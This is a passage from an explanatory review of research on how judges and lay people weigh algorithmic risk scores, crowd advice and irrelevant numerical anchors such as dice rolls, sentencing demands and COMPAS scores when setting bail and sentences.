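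This penalty differs from the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. Their participants avoided the algorithm after seeing how it had performed. Bogert's participants could judge the advice only against the picture and their own guess, and he measured how much they used that advice rather than whether they lost trust in the adviser afterward.

On hard pictures, the penalty nearly disappeared, and by Bogert's estimates people gave the doubled advice about as much weight as the correct advice, whichever label it had. Giving advice that much weight can make a guess much worse when the advice is far off. Someone who guesses 800 in a picture of 1,000 and moves halfway toward correct advice ends up at 900. If the advice is 2,000, moving halfway takes the guess to 1,400, doubling the original error.

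Harder tasks made people rely more on advice and made them worse at telling whether it was wrong. Both effects occurred with human as well as algorithmic advice, and both make commission errors (acting on wrong advice) more likely. For courts, they may matter more than the small extra preference for algorithms.

### How solid is the effect?

The p-values for the extra reliance on the algorithm for hard pictures were 0.029, 0.037 and 0.028. Each is close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, so any one experiment would be weak evidence, but the three together are stronger. The combined estimate of the effect is 0.037, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.017 to 0.057. If that is the true effect, an experiment of this size would reach significance a little under 60 percent of the time, and all three experiments would do so about one time in five. Three significant results therefore took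 some luck, but preregistration makes it less likely that they came from trying many analyses.

Bogert removed 120 participants across the three experiments because they always copied the advice or always ignored it. He had a good reason, since several people in experiment 2 wrote that they had misread an instruction to "note the source of the advice" as a request to type in the advice itself. But this means the averages leave out some of the people courts would worry about most, because a commissioner who copied every score would be an extreme case of automation bias.

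Bogert also looked for signs that people think less when an algorithm advises them. He expected them to spend less time on their second guess but found no reliable difference. However, time is a poor measure of effort on a site that pays by the task, so people may have checked less without finishing sooner. On hard pictures, people's confidence did rise more after advice labeled as an algorithm's.

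### Why difficulty might favor algorithms

Bogert's explanation is that people expect other people to be lazy. Participants may trust a crowd to count three faces, which takes little effort, but suspect that most of the 5,000 strangers didn't bother to count 3,000, a tedious task that wouldn't tire an algorithm. His experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

If people believe that the crowd's errors grow faster than the algorithm's as pictures get harder, it is reasonable for them to shift further toward the algorithm. A harder picture increases a person's own errors, so they should give every adviser more weight unless the adviser's errors grow just as fast. An adviser whose errors grow slowly should gain the most weight. People would then be using the adviser's label to judge the quality of its advice, and whether that is a mistake depends on whether their belief is true.

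### Studies that found something else

Bogert contrasts his result with two earlier ones. He cites Logg and colleagues as finding that difficulty had no effect on the preference for algorithms. Their evidence for this is weak because they did not vary the difficulty of the task. About 200 people guessed the weight of the same man in the same photograph and then rated how hard it was. Their ratings did not correlate with how much they relied on either adviser. But people who find a task hard may also differ in other ways from people who find it easy, so this result hardly conflicts with Bogert's.

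By contrast, Bogert summarizes *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) as finding that people predicting geopolitical events relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. One possible reason is that an algorithm can count a large crowd in much the same way as a small one, but uncertain political events are hard for both people and machines to predict. If so, people may have been right to rely on the algorithm more in the counting task and less in the forecasting task.

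The kind of task also seems to matter. Bogert reports that Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trust algorithms more for tasks they consider objective. He tested two tasks with no single right answer, using nearly the same labels as before.

In one experiment, 419 people wrote captions for ten pictures and then saw a suggested caption. The easy pictures were landscapes that needed an accurate description, and the hard ones were *New Yorker* cartoons that needed a joke. For each cartoon, the suggestion was the caption that had won the magazine's contest. The suggestion's labeled source had no significant effect on how much people used it, either alone or in combination with difficulty. Bogert chose cartoons partly because artificial intelligence could not yet caption them well. He describes his experiments as a snapshot of public trust in algorithms. He ran them before chatbots became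 popular, so the same labels might have different effects now.

The other task was setting bail. Bogert based short, anonymous case descriptions on public bail hearings in a large American city. In the experiment, 353 members of the public chose a bail amount, saw advice and chose again. The advice was a bail amount labeled "correct" and attributed either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 similar cases or to the average of 5,000 people who had reviewed the case. Participants gave the algorithm's advice 0.029 more weight than the crowd's, a difference that was not statistically significant and did not detectably change with difficulty.

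The experiment was a weak test of difficulty, so its result offers courts only limited reassurance. Bogert tried several ways of making bail cases feel harder or easier. In pilot tests, giving people numbers for the chances of flight and of a new offense didn't reliably make the decisions feel easier, although courts provide risk scores partly to help with hard decisions. He finally told participants that a judge had found the case easy or difficult, and assigned these statements at random. People spent about 31 percent longer on the "difficult" cases but didn't rely more on either adviser, so the experiment could hardly show whether difficulty increases reliance on algorithms more than reliance on people.

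The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the extra reliance on the algorithm in difficult cases runs from about -0.08 to 0.07, which includes zero and the 0.037 found with crowds. The interval for the label itself runs from about -0.04 to 0.10. Lay people setting bail may have no preference between the two advisers, or one nearly as strong as in the counting task.

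Three judges told Bogert that they find all their bail decisions about equally hard. If that is typical, difficulty may do little to explain when judges rely on risk scores, although judges who feel equally sure of every case may still be more accurate in some cases than in others.

### From crowds to defendants

A patient person can count the people in a photograph, but nobody at a bail hearing can tell whether the defendant will be arrested again, however closely they read the record. A case is often hard because some facts suggest a new arrest and others suggest the opposite, which makes the outcome hard for the algorithm to predict too.

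*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on predicting rearrest. It used two models built from Pennsylvania court records, each right about 66 percent of the time. The researchers called a case easy if both models confidently made the same prediction, and hard if only one predicted a new arrest. One model was wrong in every hard case, so their combined accuracy on those cases was exactly 50 percent. The 493 lay participants also did badly on hard cases, where 45 percent of their predictions were correct, compared with 73 percent on easy ones.

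Relying more on an algorithm when unsure would be a good habit for someone counting crowds, but in these hard cases the algorithm was no better than a coin flip. A judge could notice this if the score were a percentage close to 50, but it would be harder to notice if the court showed only a category such as "moderate risk".

Fogliato and colleagues told some participants after each of 15 practice cases whether the defendant had been rearrested, and these participants followed the algorithm less in later cases. In one group, their predictions matched the algorithm's 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for similar participants who had received no feedback. This fits the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them err. But the experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have lost confidence in a person just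 as quickly.

Judges don't get a list of outcomes after every 15 cases, and they mostly hear about one kind of error. A judge may read about a low-scoring defendant who was released and committed a crime, but not about a high-scoring defendant who was jailed and would have been harmless. Experience could therefore make judges trust low scores less without reducing their trust in high ones. Judges might then give the scores less weight on average, even as the scores led them to jail more people.

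In court, the human alternative to an algorithm is also very different from the average of 5,000 strangers. A judge who doubts a score can listen to a prosecutor, a public defender or a pretrial officer who has interviewed the defendant. The idea that strangers get lazy on tedious tasks doesn't apply to an officer whose job is to investigate the case. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment by Promberger and Baron in which people imagined being medical patients and followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's. Judges might likewise follow an experienced officer more often than a risk score. The crowd-counting experiments can't show whether they would, though Kennedy and colleagues included an experienced judge among the advisers in their study of legal professionals.

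Professionals may also rely less on advice from any source. Logg and colleagues asked 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public to guess the weight of a man in a photograph and make three forecasts about business and world politics. As in the other experiments, the public relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's because they had discounted advice that would have helped.

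## How strongly do irrelevant numbers move judges' decisions?

Numbers that should be irrelevant have changed judges' sentences and damage awards in many experiments, sometimes by a lot. But in most of these experiments, the number came from a prosecutor, a plaintiff or a statute, so a judge could have thought it was relevant. There is much less evidence that judges are swayed by numbers they know to be random, and little evidence that a number on one scale, such as a score out of 10, shifts a decision on another, such as a sentence in months.

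### The dice study

The best-known evidence comes from Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*. In their experiments, legal professionals read a criminal case file, saw a number and chose a sentence. Legal experts helped write the files, as Englich (2006) explains in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of this research. The files left room for disagreement, and experienced judges' decisions ranged from an acquittal to 15 months in prison in a shoplifting case, and from an acquittal to five and a half years in a rape case.

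In one experiment, participants imagined that a journalist phoned during a break in the rape trial and asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year or, for other participants, three years. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports that the participants who heard the higher number gave sentences about 32 percent longer. The journalist's question has no legal weight, but participants could have assumed that the journalist had heard a sensible figure somewhere.

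The researchers tried to rule this out by making the number random. They recruited practicing judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, at an educational conference. The participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The researchers told them that the demand was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants rated it too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence as if they were the judge. They gave about four months on average after the low demand and about six after the high one, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*.

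Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so in the next experiment they produced the number themselves by throwing dice. The researchers had loaded the dice to give the same two demands, three months or nine. Participants wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. Seventy-nine percent said the demand was not relevant to their decision, but the average sentence was about five months after a low roll and eight after a high one.

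| Source of the number | Who took part | Low and high numbers | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's question | Legal professionals | 1 year, 3 years | About 32 percent longer after the high number |
| Demand described as random | Practicing judges and prosecutors | 3 months, 9 months | About 4 months, about 6 months |
| Loaded dice | Junior lawyers | 3 months, 9 months | About 5 months, about 8 months |

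The participants who rolled the dice were junior lawyers with their first practical experience of criminal cases, although many later accounts call them judges. Sitting judges took part in the experiment with the random demand, but Englich counts them together with the prosecutors, so the result doesn't describe judges alone.

These results can be put on the same scale as the weight on advice. Suppose everyone would have given a sentence of x months without the number, and moves a share w of the way toward whatever number they see. The average sentence is then x + w(3 − x) in the low group and x + w(9 − x) in the high group. Subtracting one from the other leaves 6w, so

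w = difference between the average sentences ÷ difference between the anchors

This gives 2 ÷ 6, or 33 percent, for the random demand, and 3 ÷ 6, or 50 percent, for the dice. In the meta-analysis of advice-taking described earlier, people moved between 32 and 48 percent of the way toward real advice, depending on its apparent quality. The German lawyers therefore gave random numbers about as much weight as people usually give to advice that might help them.

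### Did expertise help?

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect of irrelevant numbers. Englich adds that experienced judges differed from junior lawyers only in feeling more certain of their equally biased sentences. In an earlier experiment she ran with Mussweiler, experienced trial judges moved toward a sentence proposed by a first-year computer science student.

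Finding no difference between two groups is weaker evidence than showing that they respond alike. But the judges' extra confidence is still worrying, because a judge who feels certain has little reason to check whether a number influenced the sentence.

### How well has the finding held up?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the dice study, and research on similar questions has had mixed results. Ordinary anchoring replicates very well. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) cites a large replication project from 2014 that found effects two to three times as large as those in the original experiments. But it also cites a 2015 paper by Glöckner and Englich in which relevant anchors influenced people and clearly irrelevant ones had no effect. Englich also co-wrote the dice study, so the 2015 result did not come from a rival laboratory trying to reproduce someone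 else's method.

Another of her experiments with Mussweiler used numbers that flashed too quickly for participants to notice. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that the effect failed to replicate in two large preregistered attempts. That failure has little bearing on experiments in which people rolled dice and wrote down the numbers themselves, but it is a reason for caution about the more striking findings in this literature.

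The procedure may also have strengthened the effect, because participants had to say whether the number was too high or too low before they chose a sentence. No law requires judges to do this. The step seems to matter. In another of Englich's experiments, junior lawyers sentenced a defendant after a spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" Imhoff and Nickolaus report that the anchoring effect can disappear when participants don't have to evaluate the spectator's demand.

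Some courts encourage a similar comparison. The Dane County commissioner often asked attorneys why they wanted something different from the printout's recommendation, which made everyone in the room consider whether the recommendation was too high or too low. A judge who glances at a printout and puts it aside may be less exposed to anchoring than one who structures the hearing around it.

### Experiments with American trial judges

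Jeffrey Rachlinski, Andrew Wistrich (a federal magistrate judge) and Chris Guthrie have tested judges for years at judicial education conferences. Their 2015 paper, *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, reviews their earlier experiments and adds four new ones, with more than 600 trial judges from three countries.

In one of the earlier experiments, federal magistrate judges read about a plaintiff whom a delivery truck had badly injured. The defendant admitted liability, so the judges only had to set damages. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss, which claimed that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them denied this frivolous motion, but this group awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from the judges who had not seen it. The motion moved the average award about 31 percent of the way toward $75,000.

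In another experiment, administrative law judges decided how much to award a secretary whose supervisor had used racial slurs against her and fired her when she complained. She mentioned a similar case on a "court TV show". The median award was $6,250 when she didn't say how much the television plaintiff had won, and $50,000 when she said it was $415,300. The award was eight times as large, although the judges moved only about 11 percent of the way toward the number she mentioned. An extreme anchor can therefore change a decision substantially even when judges give it little weight.

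The same researchers found that judges used numbers they were legally required to ignore. Judges who learned in a settlement conference that the plaintiff wanted at least $10 million awarded more than judges who did not, and those who heard that the plaintiff would accept $175,000 awarded less. The materials included a reminder that they could not use information from settlement talks. Bankruptcy judges set a higher interest rate on a restructured loan if they knew that the original rate was 21 percent, even after a reminder that the Supreme Court considered the original rate irrelevant.

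Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that most of these numbers carried some information. A plaintiff who would accept $175,000 probably has a weaker case than one who demands $10 million, so a judge influenced by the figure may be reasoning well about the facts while breaking a rule of evidence. Similarly, a judge who relies on a COMPAS score may be reasoning well while breaking the limits that *Loomis* put on its use.

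One of the new experiments avoided most of this difficulty by changing only the unit of measurement. At a 2010 conference in Denver, judges from across the United States read about a man who had pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter for stabbing another customer in a bar. Half the judges had to give his sentence in years and half in months.

| Unit on the answer sheet | Judges who answered | Average sentence | Median sentence |
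|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 71 | 9.7 years | 9 years |
| Months | 60 | 5.5 years | 5 years |

Only 13 of the 60 judges who answered in months gave more than nine years, the median for judges who answered in years. Experience, gender and political party did not significantly change the effect. Some states use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones, so the word "years" could have made the crime seem worse. The researchers doubt this explanation, because the whole distribution of sentences shifted and every judge knows that manslaughter is serious.

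This result matters for courts that design forms and printouts. Nobody had suggested a sentence to these judges, but a choice that a clerk could have made without much thought was associated with a difference of about four years in their sentences.

### When both sides name a number

Most courtroom anchoring experiments give participants only one suggested number, but a real judge usually hears from both sides. In a preregistered experiment, Imhoff and Nickolaus therefore showed 475 German law students one demand from the prosecution and one from the defense. They did not ask the students to compare either demand with the right sentence.

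The students read a file about a man who surprised his partner at a bar, saw her kissing another man and killed him with a blow from a bottle. They had to set a prison sentence for manslaughter, for which German law allows a particularly wide range. The researchers varied the two demands and their order.

| Prosecution demand | Defense demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defense first |
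|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89 months | 88 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 103 months | 103 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 85 months | 86 months |

Both demands affected the sentence, regardless of their order. The average sentence rose by 13 to 15 months when the prosecution asked for 48 more months, and fell by 17 to 18 months when the defense asked for 48 fewer. This experiment does not support the argument by Englich and others that prosecutors gain an unfair advantage by speaking first, as they do in German courts.

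The students' sentences varied more when the two sides' demands were further apart. When the demands were 30 months apart, the sentences had a standard deviation of 14 or 21 months, depending on the order of the demands. When they were 126 months apart, it was 31 or 28 months. Some students seem to have started from the prosecution's number and others from the defense's. The midpoint between the demands was the same in both cases, so the sentences would not have spread out like this if every student had split the difference. A wide gap between the two sides therefore makes a defendant's sentence depend more on which judge hears the case.

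The students may have behaved quite sensibly, since both demands came from legal experts who had studied the case.

The experiment also suggests that a second number can offset the first. A public defender who thinks a recommended bail amount is too high may do better to propose a specific lower amount than to argue only that the recommendation is wrong. This works less well if the first number has already influenced the defender's proposal. Englich found that defense attorneys shift their recommendations toward the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. The printout could have had a similar effect in Dane County, where both attorneys had it before they spoke.

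### Why would an irrelevant number have any effect?

Psychologists have known about anchoring since 1974, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Participants first spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65 and said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number. Those who got 65 gave higher estimates than those who got 10. The effect is easy to produce, but researchers still disagree about what causes it, and the competing explanations lead to different predictions about risk scores.

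Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust toward a more reasonable answer and stop too soon, which is called insufficient adjustment. In a later version of the theory, people stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. A judge who thinks anything from four to eight months would be fair might adjust down from an anchor of nine months and stop at eight, or up from an anchor of three months and stop at four.

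If adjusting away from an anchor takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time in any of them. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was either double or half the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 kilometers more after the high anchors than after the low ones. People with a two-minute limit finished much faster than the others, but the anchors did not influence them significantly more.

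That study was a weaker test than it seems, because people with the time limit did not report feeling more hurried than people without one. Still, none of the four studies supported the prediction, even though they used different tasks and different ways of limiting time. Short hearings may make judges rely on scores for other reasons, but there is little evidence that they do so by making judges stop adjusting away from the score too early.

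According to a second theory, selective accessibility, people briefly consider whether the anchor could be the right answer, which brings to mind facts that support it, and these facts influence the sentence. A lawyer who wonders whether a shoplifter deserves nine months may think of her 11 earlier thefts, while one who wonders about three months may think of how little she took. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this theory in their fourth study and found that incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high anchor than after a low one.

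Later tests have been less favorable. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified, citing Harris and colleagues (2019) and Bahník (2021). But in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) thought that selective accessibility and a newer theory, scale distortion, might each explain some cases of anchoring.

In scale distortion, the anchor changes how large a number seems, not what people think about the case. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon had people estimate the weight of a raccoon and then a giraffe, or the reverse. People who started with the raccoon gave lower weights for the giraffe, presumably because 1,000 pounds seems enormous after a figure like 20 pounds. But starting with the raccoon did not change their estimates of the giraffe's height, how many lions it would feed or how many grand pianos would balance it, so they were picturing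 the same giraffe and translating it into pounds differently.

Rachlinski and colleagues favor this kind of explanation for several of their results. Two judges could agree about how bad a stabbing was and still give different sentences if one sentenced in months and the other in years, because "108 months" sounds longer than "nine years". Scale distortion may also explain why a cap on damages can increase awards, as it did in another of their experiments. The cap shows judges how large an award can be, which makes a modest one seem too small.

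People may also treat the number as a hint. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a sentence will be more than three years probably has a reason for choosing three. This explains the effect of prosecutors' demands well, and perhaps the effect of the journalist's question. It does not explain an effect from dice, so it matters a great deal whether the dice result is reliable.

### How large is the effect across studies?

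Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 93 separate results and 8,549 participants. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In studies with a control group that saw no anchor, d was 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). In studies without a control group, it was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12). The second figure is probably larger because these studies compare a high anchor with a low one, so the two groups move in opposite directions.

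These figures convert to the same kind of probability as the AUC. If sentences follow a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.58 means there is about a 66 percent chance that a randomly chosen person who saw a high anchor will give a longer sentence than a randomly chosen person who saw none. If the anchor had no effect, the chance would be 50 percent. A d of 0.91 corresponds to about 74 percent.

The true effects may be smaller, because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect, and Bystranowski and colleagues saw some signs of this publication bias in the legal research. They also found preliminary evidence that the effect depends on legal expertise and on the anchor's relevance to the case, which is a reason not to treat the German finding on expertise as settled. Orr and Guthrie's earlier meta-analysis of negotiations found a somewhat smaller anchoring effect among professionals,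 but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review, combines 2,601 results from every field. It finds an average effect of 0.825 in Hedges' g (a version of d corrected for small samples), close to the legal figure for studies without control groups. The review finds extensive publication bias, but the average remains large after correcting for it.

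The average also combines kinds of anchors that had very different effects. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, when it concerned a different dimension from the judgment, or when people saw it without comparing it with anything. Incentives for accuracy and attempts to reduce the bias also weakened the effect.

| Feature of the number | German dice experiment | Prosecutor's demand in court | COMPAS score at sentencing |
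|---|---|---|---|
| Random? | Yes | No | No |
| Same scale as the decision? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must the decision-maker compare it with the right answer? | Yes | No | No |

The numbers in the dice experiment were random, which seems to weaken anchoring, but the experiment also had two features that seem to strengthen it. The large effect it found could be real, but the wider evidence suggests a new dice study would probably find a smaller one. A prosecutor's demand is a better example of an anchor likely to matter in court, because the judge has reasons to take it seriously and can copy it directly into the judgment.

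### Evidence from real courts

Experiments on judges leave out much of what happens in court. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of these experiments, Engel (2022) points out that procedural rules tightly control real judges, who must also justify any departure from existing legal doctrine. Each of these constraints might change how a judge uses a number, and testing them all together is hard.

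Court records show that sentences and bail decisions follow what prosecutors and probation officers request. In a California felony court, for example, judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence in more than 80 percent of cases. But this agreement doesn't prove that the requests influenced the judges, since serious crimes lead to both high requests and long sentences.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whose research Rachlinski and colleagues summarize, used arithmetic errors in Maryland to test whether recommended sentences influence judges. Officials there calculate the recommended sentence on a form, and sometimes they make a mistake that changes the recommendation without changing the crime or the defendant's record. If judges give different sentences in these cases than in similar cases with correct recommendations, the recommendation itself has probably influenced them. The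 researchers found that the errors did influence sentences.

The judges in this study were sentencing real defendants, so it avoids the main weakness of the experiments. But a judge who doesn't know about the mistake has good reason to follow the recommendation, which is normally correct and which judges are legally expected to consider. The result shows that wrong official numbers affect sentences, but it doesn't show that judges anchor on numbers they know to be meaningless.

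Anchoring alone probably doesn't explain the result either. A simple anchor should pull decisions up as well as down, but the Maryland judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high. They may have used the ones that were too low to justify leniency they already favored.

Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2011) studied videotapes of real jury deliberations and found that jurors may react less favorably to a plaintiff's request for damages than mock jurors usually do. They concluded that warnings about such anchors had been overstated. In most bail hearings, however, judges decide alone, so no one deliberates with them about a number after the attorneys have finished.

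### From sentencing demands to risk scores

The courtroom experiments apply most directly to recommendations with a dollar figure. Suppose the Dane County commissioner would have set bail at $500, and the printout shows a recommendation of $2,500. If he gives the recommendation a weight of 0.3, similar to the weights in several of the experiments above, he will set bail at $1,100. The recommendation might also shift the attorneys' bail requests, which might then influence him too. A court could keep the scores and remove this risk by taking the dollar amounts off its grid, as APPR now advises.

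A score shown as a percentage could also anchor a judge's estimate of the risk, since both are on the same scale. Researchers have tested this mostly with lay people.

Unlike a number of months, a COMPAS score of 7 cannot be copied into a prison term. If anchoring works only by distorting a scale, a score of 7 out of 10 should not change how long 24 months seems. If it works by bringing facts to mind, a high score could make a judge think about the defendant's worst conduct and give a longer sentence, even though the score is not in months. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weak or no effects for anchors from other dimensions, which suggests that the number itself probably matters little. In many pretrial decisions, the judge only chooses whether to release someone, so there is no number to distort.

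A high COMPAS score may still lengthen a sentence by making the defendant seem more dangerous. An experiment could separate this effect from anchoring on the number by showing some judges a score of 7 out of 10 and others the same score as 70 out of 100. If the second group gave longer sentences, the size of the number would be affecting their decisions. If both groups gave the same sentences, but longer ones than judges who saw a low score, the two groups would be responding to the assessment of risk, and changing the scale on the printout would not reduce the effect.

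## Do risk scores pull lay people's predictions of reoffending?

Risk scores do pull lay people's predictions, but how far depends on how people have to answer. When members of the public rate a defendant's risk on the same scale as the score, their ratings move roughly 35 to 60 percent of the way toward it. Yes-or-no predictions usually stay the same as they would have been without the score. The scores often improve people's predictions, because in these experiments they tend to be more accurate than the participants.

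Most of this evidence is several years old. The main experiments were published between 2019 and 2024, and researchers recruited lay participants through websites that pay people for small tasks.

### The standard experiment

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, ran a typical experiment in June 2018. Their 554 participants each read 25 short profiles of real felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. The profiles gave age, race, gender, offense and criminal history. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, in steps of 10 percentage points. A random group of 304 also saw a risk score, and the other 250 did not. The score came from a model with an AUC of 0.67, about as good as the tools courts use.

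The researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do, so they could grade every estimate:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. A participant who predicts an 80 percent chance of either event earns 0.96 if one occurs and 0.36 if not. Participants' bonuses depended on this reward, which is highest on average when people report what they believe.

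| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score improved people's predictions, but they would have done even better by copying it. Only 24 percent of those who saw it predicted better than the score did over their 25 cases.

None of these rewards is impressive. About 30 percent of the defendants in the full dataset missed court or were arrested. If the same was true of the defendants in the experiment, a person who answered "30 percent" every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the people who had the score. Participants without the score often guessed far too high, so the score may have helped partly by showing people that most defendants attend court and aren't arrested.

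To measure the score's influence, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average estimates for each defendant. On average, the estimates from the group that saw the score were 61 percent of the way from the other group's estimates to the score. The group that saw the score gave it more weight than their own judgment, but still relied on it too little.

People were also bad at telling when to rely on the score. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the score's accuracy had no significant relationship with how accurate it had been in their own cases. They could tell roughly how much the score had influenced them. But someone who knows they rely on a score more than other people do may still not know what they would have decided about a particular defendant without it.

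### Black and white defendants

Green and Chen also found that the score affected predictions about Black and white defendants differently. When the score was higher than the estimate people made without seeing it, participants moved 68 percent of the way toward it for Black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. When it was lower, they moved about 60 percent of the way for both.

Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a small difference in practice. This gap was statistically significant when the researchers counted every prediction separately, but not when they averaged the predictions for each defendant. The difference in influence came mainly from cases where the score was about 10 points above the unaided estimate.

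Participants were also more likely to go above the score for Black defendants (30 percent of predictions) than for white defendants (22 percent). Race had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the defendants' records and other characteristics. Participants went higher for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and the Black defendants had more of these on average. The score already included those facts, so participants were probably counting them twice, as a judge with a PSA report might.

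In a later experiment, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) looked for the same racial difference in how people respond to a score and did not find it. They used a model that included race, because models without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black offenders, so the experiment is an imperfect replication. It is reasonable to check for the racial difference in courts, but it isn't an established fact about how people use scores.

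### What happened when researchers changed the scores

Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) ran two experiments with COMPAS scores, and the results seem at first to contradict each other. In the first experiment, 225 people read profiles of the same 40 defendants from Broward County, rated each defendant's risk, and predicted whether he or she would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the real COMPAS scores, and a third saw the scores with a written warning.

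People who did not see the scores were right 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for those who saw them and 53.5 percent for those who also saw the warning. The scores had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. COMPAS itself was right 65 percent of the time, so participants could have done better by following its scores.

The scores may still have influenced participants. A score can change many answers and leave accuracy the same if it causes as many mistakes as it corrects. It can also change a participant's risk rating without changing their yes-or-no answer.

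In the second experiment, the researchers lowered each defendant's COMPAS score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, within limits of 0 and 10. The first group rated the defendants 3.88 on average, and the second rated them 5.96.

The two versions of a score never differed by more than six points, so a difference of 2.08 in the ratings means that people moved their ratings at least 35 percent of the way toward the score they saw. Vaccaro and Waldo calculated this percentage for each defendant and got an average of 57 percent. At those rates, a clerical error that raised a score by three points would raise a lay reader's rating by one to two points.

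Vaccaro and Waldo call this anchoring, but it could also be ordinary advice-taking. Participants believed they were looking at real COMPAS scores, and they read only a few lines about each defendant, so they had little chance to notice that a score was wrong.

### Changing a yes to a no

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, seem to have found a much weaker effect. They asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 Broward County defendants would commit a crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction and could change their own. The researchers told them the program was right 68 percent of the time.

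Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6 percent), and their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this result when they describe the effect of algorithmic advice in the laboratory as modest.

The 7.6 percent figure makes the influence look smaller than it was, because participants already agreed with the program in 72 percent of cases and had no reason to change those answers. They disagreed with it 1,458 times, and 340 of the changes were toward its prediction. So when the program contradicted people, they gave in 23 percent of the time. (The other 50 changes were away from the program's prediction.)

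Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also concluded that the program influenced participants more when it predicted no new crime. They had expected this because the law presumes innocence. Participants switched their predictions to "no" twice as often as to "yes", but they had predicted far more crimes than the program had, which gave them many more chances to switch to "no".

| Program's prediction | Disagreements before | Disagreements after | Reduction |
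|---|---|---|---|
| New crime | 309 | 229 | 26% |
| No new crime | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |

When people disagreed with the program, they were slightly more likely to switch to its prediction if it predicted a crime. In court, the same tool could make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher, so its overall effect would depend on what judges believed before they saw its prediction.

Advice can also affect people who don't change their answers. Participants were about one point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the program agreed with them. Agreement was probably more common in easy cases, which would explain some of the difference in confidence. But in the 2022 experiment with two models described earlier, Fogliato and colleagues controlled how often the algorithm agreed with people in difficult cases. More agreement made people more confident, unless they also learned whether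 the defendants had been arrested. It did not consistently make them rely on the algorithm more. A judge whose first impression matches the score might feel less need to keep checking.

### One experiment, two kinds of answer

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked for both probability estimates and yes-or-no predictions in the same experiment, so their results help explain why the other studies disagree. Their 531 participants read about people sentenced in Pennsylvania. For each offender, participants estimated the chance of a new arrest within three years and then predicted whether it would happen. They practiced on 14 cases without a score and learned the outcome of each. In the next 25 cases, they saw a percentage risk score but did not learn the outcomes.

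About half of the participants saw the score together with the profile. The others answered first, then saw the score and could revise. Those who revised moved their percentage estimates an average of 37 percent of the way toward the score, which is a typical weight for people to give advice. But they changed only 10 percent of their yes-or-no answers, and the share matching the prediction implied by the score rose from 61.7 to 65.4 percent.

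People's yes-or-no predictions did not always match their probability estimates because they did not treat 50 percent as the dividing line. When they put the chance of a new arrest below 50 percent, they still predicted an arrest about a quarter of the time. Someone might lower an estimate from 48 to 40 percent after seeing a score of 30 percent, and answer "yes" both times. A study that recorded only the yes-or-no answers would miss the score's influence on this person.

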